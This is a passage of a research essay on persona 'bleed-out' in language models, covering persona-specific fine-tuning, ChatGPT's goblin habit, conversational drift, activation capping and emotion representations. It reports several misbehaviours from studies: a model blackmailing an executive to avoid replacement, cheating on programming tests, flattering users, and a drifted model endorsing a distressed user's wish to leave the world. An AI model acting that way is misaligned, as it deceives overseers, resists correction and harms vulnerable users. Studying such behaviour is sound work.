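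Zhao and colleagues ran a large part of this experiment. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins, flatter users, cheat on programming tests or reason briefly. They did the training under 15 system prompts, most of which assigned personas such as an angel, a merchant or a secretary, and tested each of the 120 resulting models under other prompts. The further a persona was from the default before training, the more the new habit stayed confined to that persona, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

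The *Dungeons & Dragons* study suggested the reverse for people, since players whose characters were their opposites reported the most bleed-out. But those players may simply have noticed more of it. Zhao and colleagues' result fits better with Waern's suggestion that people who put more of themselves into a character are more likely to carry something from it into their own lives.

In another test, the researchers trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. They put the same line before every conversation. In one version, they used that line to tell the model it was a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned replies to general questions.

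| Line before every training conversation | Misaligned with the same line | Misaligned under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Homunculus persona | 67.0% | 27.7% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |

The persona contained the misbehaviour better than a date or a number did, but misalignment was still about two fifths as common under other prompts as in the role. Penalising any change in the default assistant's replies during training cut the 27.7% to 2.4%. The figures for other prompts are averages that include three more personas, so they don't show exactly how the default assistant changed.

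The homunculus also gave the same financial advice as the models with a date or a number. Nobody had rewritten the advice in the voice of an alchemist's creation, so the experiment tested the effect of labelling replies with a role more than that of performing one.

### ChatGPT's goblins

A performed role apparently changed ChatGPT's default assistant. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt described a playful and wise AI mentor. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward OpenAI used to train this personality tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its references to goblins.

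OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. GPT-5.5 also tended to mention the creatures, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

The goblins are identifiable, and they appeared in replies to users who had no interest in them. This makes the case a good candidate for procedural bleed-out, if a favourite metaphor counts as a habit. But the case lacks a matched control, such as a second model with the same training except for the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also found many goblins among the examples for GPT-5.5's later fine-tuning and describes a loop in which a model's own replies become training data. Some goblins may have reached the default assistant this way, as ordinary examples with no role attached.

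The effect appears weaker in the released models than in the training figures, and the habit stayed mostly in the Nerdy personality. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, references to goblins rose by 3,881% in that personality and by 64% in the default one, but fell in the Efficient and Professional personalities.

Training on fictional or historical roles can have more serious effects. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) examined 95 models, each fine-tuned to play a particular role. The average score for portraying the role rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the safety score on a test of harmful requests fell from 98.46 to 74.78. The drop in safety varied with the character's traits. It would count as bleed-out only if it remained after the models stopped playing their roles, because a model playing a villain may help with a crime just to stay in character. It would also have to exceed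 the drop from fine-tuning on harmless material, which can itself weaken safety training.

### Telling a story instead of playing a part

In the *Story Imprinting* experiment, the model told stories about characters rather than playing them. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser started to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The default assistant then did the same in 16% of test conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. After training on 6,000 stories without sabotage, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

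Preferences also transferred from the characters to the model. In one set of stories, the advisers' body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets, although they never said so and still gave good advice about them. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories. The stories contained no such choice for the model to copy.

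The assistant took on more from characters who resembled it. In some stories, helpful characters talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive ones talked about crows. The assistant later showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it talked about crows more often than bees. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that habits spread further from personas close to the default.

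It is also difficult to explain as the selection of a ready-made character from pretraining, which is how Marks and colleagues describe the assistant's origin, because pretraining text presumably contains few helpful people who start talking about bees whenever they hear the word "don't".

The work with these stories was better controlled than the goblin case, and the traits clearly came from the characters. But the model narrated the characters in the third person, as a novelist or game master would. If narration alone can change the default assistant, a trait that appears in the assistant after role-play training may not come from the role-play itself. A researcher could test this by training one copy of a model on stories about the captain and another on the same scenes written as conversations in which the model speaks as him.

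## 2026: what remains of a persona later in a conversation

A persona can also affect the default assistant without further training. Suppose a model plays the pirate captain in an hour-long story and, after the user ends the game, still says "landlubber" while helping with a tax form. The weights haven't changed, so the insult must come from the text of the conversation. This would be temporary bleed-out, closer to a player being snappish at the party after a larp than to one taking charge of meetings for months.

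### Why a persona can outlast its role

For each new reply, the model draws on the whole context, which still includes the instruction to play the captain. When the user says the game is over, this only adds a line at the end, so the earlier instruction may keep some influence. The captain's many replies also set a pattern for the model to continue.

Deleting the story removes both influences. If only the tax question remains, the model receives the same input as in a fresh conversation, so with the same weights it is exactly as likely to insult the user. This follows from how the model works and needs no experiment. The player of The Man had no such remedy, because he still remembered *The Journey* after he went home.

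There is some evidence that a language model can infer a character from earlier scenes. In *ANIMASK* (2026), language models played characters in simulated story worlds. When a model had a description of its character, the knowledge, relationships and traits it portrayed matched that description closely, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical run showed no decline. Without the description, the model at first inferred the character from the world and the scenes already played, but moved away from it as the transcript grew. In one story, Sela investigated and confronted people when the model had her description, and waited or approached cautiously when it didn't.

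Earlier scenes can therefore sustain a character for a while without an instruction. But the models in *ANIMASK* were still acting in the story, whereas a model that has just been told the game is over has an added cue to drop the character.

### Experiments that come close to ending a role

A direct test would end a role openly, then compare the assistant's next replies with those of a matched control. Several experiments include parts of this test.

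In Fraile Navarro's work on the agent Paul, a conversation with a person seemed to keep the persona going after the software stopped sending the persona prompt. But nobody had told these agents to stop being Paul, and the control agents kept the persona throughout, so the comparison can't show how an assistant behaves after a role ends.

In five other conversations, he supplied Paul's description, left it out for a turn and then restored it. Each time, the agent treated Paul as a third party while the description was missing and spoke as Paul again once it was restored, so the turn in between had no obvious lasting effect. Contradicting the agent worked less well. Ordinary conversation resumed in only 13 of 37 sessions in which the description was missing and the user contradicted the agent. If a model playing a pirate captain behaves similarly, a developer who changes the system prompt will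 end the role more reliably than a user who objects in the chat.

*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) replaced one personality with another in the middle of a conversation with vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The models mostly adopted the second personality, but generally showed it more weakly than when it was their only one. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, models told to be low in openness scored 1.0 when that was their only personality and 2.3 when it was their second. For low agreeableness, the scores were 2.0 and 2.3.

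The first personality may have partly persisted, much as the *Dragon Age* player's loyalty to her old character limited her new one. Any instruction might also have less effect in a longer conversation, whatever came before it. Comparing these models with ones that spent the first half of the conversation without an assigned personality would help separate the two explanations.

Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with ten unrelated questions for the first turn, then asked harmful questions in the second, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply lay from the default assistant on their axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The character also mattered, since demons gave more harmful replies than angels at about the same distance. Bleed-out requires this kind of identifiable content, but the user hadn't ended the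 role, so the model may still have been playing the character.

One longer conversation shows a role fading. Qwen 3 32B began by playing an information broker who helps people with insider trading. When the user asked about the broker's background, the model's activations moved further from the assistant. They moved back when the user asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Once the activations had returned to the assistant's usual range, the user asked about getting a fake passport. Across repeated runs, the model refused half the time, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

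A refusal rate of one half is still low for an assistant. When they had no role to play, the three models in the study gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a different set of questions. The broker may therefore still have influenced the model's decisions after the axis had stopped showing him, though again, nobody had ended his role.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that practical requests weaken a persona faster than interviews do, even after accounting for differences in conversation length. A test question about a tax form may therefore bring back the assistant by itself and hide bleed-out that would have shown up in a chat about the user's weekend, so an experimenter should try both.

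She could also copy the conversation at the end of the pirate story and vary what comes before the next question.

| What the context contains before the question | What the comparison would help to show |
|---|---|
| The full story, with the model speaking as the captain | The total effect of having played him |
| The same story, told by the model in the third person | Whether speaking as the captain matters more than writing about him |
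| An equally long discussion of pirates | How much the subject and length explain |
| A short summary of the story | How much survives without the captain's own words |

In each version, the user would say that this part of the conversation was over. The user would then ask the question immediately in some copies and after ten or twenty ordinary messages in others, which would show how quickly the effect fades.

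### Drift without an assigned persona

The default assistant can also change during a conversation even when nobody asks it to play a character. Lu and colleagues studied this in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they invented five users and gave each one 20 topics, which produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another model played the user, and the model under study had no system prompt.

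During coding and writing, the models' activations drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They moved much further away in the therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened in Gemma, Qwen and Llama with each of the three models that played the user, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulated user. Human volunteers might still steer a conversation differently.

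The researchers then compared the meaning of about 15,000 user messages with the replies that followed. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the replies' positions on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to the assistant. Emotional confessions and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most on the latest message, although that message also reflects everything the user has read so far. If this applies after role-play too, changing the subject should often be enough to bring the assistant back.

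Some of the drift was dangerous. In one conversation, a user who believed they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had been cautious at first, but it replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

None of this is bleed-out, because no role had ended and there was no character for the new behaviour to come from. A model that grows more intense during a conversation about consciousness resembles a person who gets carried away in a late-night argument. She may say things she would never say otherwise, but she isn't playing a character.

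The user had arguably assigned the assistant a role without saying so, by treating it as an only friend. The model's promises of lasting companionship would then be part of that role while it continued. They would count as possible bleed-out only if the same intimacy appeared after the user had clearly moved on to something else, and didn't appear in a matched conversation without the friendship.

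### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping. At several stages of the model's calculation, it applies this rule:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards the assistant's end. The threshold τ is the lowest value of ⟨h, v⟩ that the rule allows. Suppose v has length 1, τ is 10 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 7. The minimum is then −3, so the rule adds three units in the assistant's direction and raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 10. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

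The best threshold for capping was close to the assistant's average position. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned dangerous personas by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages, the capped models hedged about AI consciousness and encouraged isolated users to contact other people. Real users might have reacted differently to these replies, so the later parts of each replay are less informative than the first few changed replies.

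Capping limits how far the activations can move but leaves the captain's lines in the context. It might reduce bleed-out after the pirate story, but using it during the story would make the captain more like the assistant. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role of the information broker but suggested ethical alternatives or refused. This is safer behaviour for the developer, but as a performance it looks like induced bleed-in.

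### Long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. Real programming sessions can last much longer, because an agent reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes over thousands of steps. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 57 such sessions, mostly software work, donated by 29 people.

The researchers copied a session at a chosen point and asked the copy something unrelated to its task, such as which programming language it liked best. They discarded the copy afterward so that their questions couldn't influence the original session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. One model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the real session.

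Another model scored each reply from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fully assistant-like. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the session. The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, nearly all of them at 12 points. Seventeen had gaps of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's was close to zero. Claude had written the agent's side of the session, so some of the drift in other companies' models may be imitation of Claude.

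The average effect across all the sessions is less certain. In the main test of Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was only 0.165, and five judge models disagreed even about whether it was positive. They agreed more about which models drifted most. In an extension in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6's was near zero.

The sessions also included 169 cases of context compaction, in which the agent's software shortens the history to free up space. Drift changed by an average of only −0.03 after compaction, within the range that Ding and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat as no meaningful change. Drift was present at the first points they measured, and excerpts from unrelated sessions caused a similar amount, so a shortened history of programming work may be enough to maintain it.

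Compaction might work differently after a pirate story. A summary could record that the user and the model played a game and leave out all the captain's insults. It could also keep the instruction to play the captain but lose the message that ended the game, and he might then return. The coding sessions can't show which is more likely.

Ding and colleagues brought nearly every model close to the top score by inserting a single reminder of about 78 tokens before the question. The reminder stated, among other things, that an AI assistant has no aesthetic preferences. Because the questions asked about preferences and similar matters, it supplied part of the answer the researchers wanted. On new tasks that required a strict format, the reminder improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but no more than a similar insertion that didn't mention the assistant's identity. The researchers therefore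 regard the reminder as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift.

A preference for Python isn't bleed-out either, since no character in the session liked Python first. Copying a conversation and questioning the copy would still suit an experiment on role-play, as long as the control was a real conversation about pirates and not filler.

### Whose fear is it?

Emotional bleed-out would require the captain to leave something like a feeling behind. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion.

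The directions respond to more than emotional words. When a user cheerfully reported taking a painkiller, the "terrified" direction was more active if the dose was dangerous. The directions also affect what the model does. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" direction made it rarer.

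Sofroniew and colleagues then varied the emotions of both speakers in dialogues between a person and an assistant. They found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a second, nearly unrelated set for the emotions of the other party. Neither set was specific to the assistant. The same pattern appeared when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2", and the directions found in stories about fictional characters closely resembled those for the current speaker. The researchers can't rule out that they missed other representations specific to the assistant.

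If the captain is afraid of a storm, the model therefore probably represents his fear much as it would represent the assistant's. Embodied cognition gives a similar reason to expect a player's feelings and her character's to blur somewhat. But a shared representation doesn't by itself make the captain's fear persist in the model, just as using the same word for two people's fear doesn't make the second person afraid.

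The directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a detector on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

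A feeling mentioned early in a conversation can affect how the model processes later text. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's later layers, activity along the "happy" direction differed between the two versions during the party description, and it differed by a large amount just before the assistant replied. The model can also retrieve an earlier emotion when the text returns to the person who had it. The captain's fear can reappear when the user mentions ships, even if it didn't stay active throughout the tax questions.

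The moment just before a reply would be a good place to look for emotional bleed-out. In eight test conversations, activity at that moment correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. A researcher could test whether "afraid" is more active just before a reply when the model has played a frightened captain than when it has told the same story in the third person.

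The wording of a reply isn't always a reliable guide to the model's internal state. Strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" made it cheat more often on programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its text. Measuring activations could provide a way to detect bleed in a language model independently of what it writes. Role-playing scholars have no such instrument for bleed below Hugaas's perception threshold.

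Such an instrument would detect what Sofroniew and colleagues call functional emotions, patterns of expression and behaviour that work somewhat as emotions do in people. They stress these patterns don't imply any subjective experience. If the captain's fear made the assistant more cautious about a tax return, that would be a functional counterpart to emotional bleed-out. The player of The Man reported feeling afraid, but no measurement of activations has shown that a model feels anything.

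### Questionnaires about anxiety

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 a human anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The model averaged 30.8 before any of these texts, 67.8 after an account of a traumatic experience of about 300 words, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the account. Neutral texts raised the score less than the traumatic accounts did, and were less effective than the relaxation exercises at lowering it again.

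The traumatic account was still in the context during the relaxation exercise, which may be why the score didn't return to its starting point. Deleting the account would have returned it there completely. Debriefing a player is more like adding the exercise than deleting the account, since it gives her something new to think about without removing what happened.

GPT-4 had no assigned persona in this experiment, but the accounts were in the first person. When the next prompt asked whether "I am tense" was true, the model may have answered partly as the narrator. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the questionnaire answers and don't claim that GPT-4 was anxious. Their result shows that emotional text affects how a model describes itself. An experiment on bleed-out would have to separate this effect from the effect of playing a character.

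### What indirect bleed would require

Suppose the captain has a cabin boy flogged and feels no remorse, but after the game the assistant says it feels terrible about what it did. Under Montola's distinction, this would look like indirect bleed, because the player's response differs from the character's.

A polite assistant might say the same after reading about a flogging in a novel, or because it expects the user to want an apology. The response would count as indirect bleed only if it depended on the captain's act having been in some sense the assistant's own. A researcher could test this with two versions of the scene, one in which the model wrote the captain's lines and one in which the user did. If the response is indirect bleed, the "guilty" direction should be more active before the assistant's reply in the first version. It should also show little activity while the captain gives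 the order, because otherwise the guilt might be the captain's.

Even this result could have another explanation. Assistants learn to take responsibility for their earlier replies, for instance when they correct a calculation. The model might treat the flogging as a bad reply that it should apologise for, which would be closer to a player's ordinary guilt about frightening another player than to bleed. Asking the assistant what it regrets could help distinguish the two, although its answer might be only a plausible continuation of the conversation.

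Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions for the other speaker's emotions also seem to include how the present speaker might react to them. A model can therefore represent a reaction that differs from the emotion that prompted it, which makes indirect bleed conceivable. The finding does not show whether a model would react this way to a character it has just played.

### Memory and relationships

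Most of these effects should end with the conversation, but memory features can preserve some. These features store notes from one conversation and add some of them to the context of later ones, so material from a role can return.

In a pirate game, the captain might promote the user to first mate and promise to ask about the ship's repairs every morning. If the memory feature stores the nickname and the promise but not that they belonged to a game, the default assistant might greet the user as its first mate a week later and ask about the repairs. Both details are identifiable, the user hasn't requested them, and an assistant without the notes wouldn't produce them. This would be a plausible counterpart to relationship bleed-out, because a form of address and an expectation would have carried over along with the captain's tone. Recording that the details came from a pirate game might prevent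 it.

The case would be different if the user had asked the assistant to keep using the nickname. Nothing would cross between characters, either, if a companion app presented the same persona every day. The persona's fondness for the user may become more elaborate as the notes accumulate, but it still belongs to that persona. Bleed becomes possible when another persona or the default assistant receives the notes.

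*Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) describes a system that controls which changes a persona keeps. It stores the persona's general dispositions, typical ways of adapting to situations and life story as lasting beliefs, separate from its current state. These beliefs stay fixed while the persona responds to a situation. A proposed change takes effect only if it meets standards of evidence set in advance, and the system can reconsider changes it has rejected or postponed. The paper demonstrates the system with material from all 141 episodes of the television series *Young Sheldon*.

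This resembles Hugaas's account of integration and rejection. But the system is supposed to develop the persona, so lasting changes to the persona are intended and wouldn't count as bleed. The demonstration tested whether the parts of the system worked together, not whether one persona's memories could end up in another. A developer who wanted to prevent that could store each persona's notes separately.

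### The user's own attachment

A user can become attached to a persona even if nothing remains of it in the model. Someone who misses the captain is much like the *Dragon Age* players who missed Alistair. If the user had also played the first mate, the attachment might be bleed-out in the original sense, from the user's character to the user, but it still wouldn't be evidence of bleed in the model.

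The two are easy to confuse because each side responds to the other. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people exchanged messages with two versions of GPT-4, one instructed to imitate an anxious state and the other a non-anxious one. The anxious version wrote more negative messages and fewer positive ones, and the tone of participants' messages was associated with that of GPT-4's. A persona's manner may therefore influence how people write to it, and their messages become part of the context for its next reply.

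After the pirate story, a user who is still fond of the captain may write more warmly. The assistant may answer in kind simply because the message is friendly, especially if the latest message has as much influence as Lu and colleagues found. The user may still take the reply as a sign that the captain's affection has survived. An experiment could rule out the effect of friendlier messages by using the same prewritten ones after the role-play and after the control conversation. Any extra warmth after the role-play would then have to come from the earlier part of the conversation.
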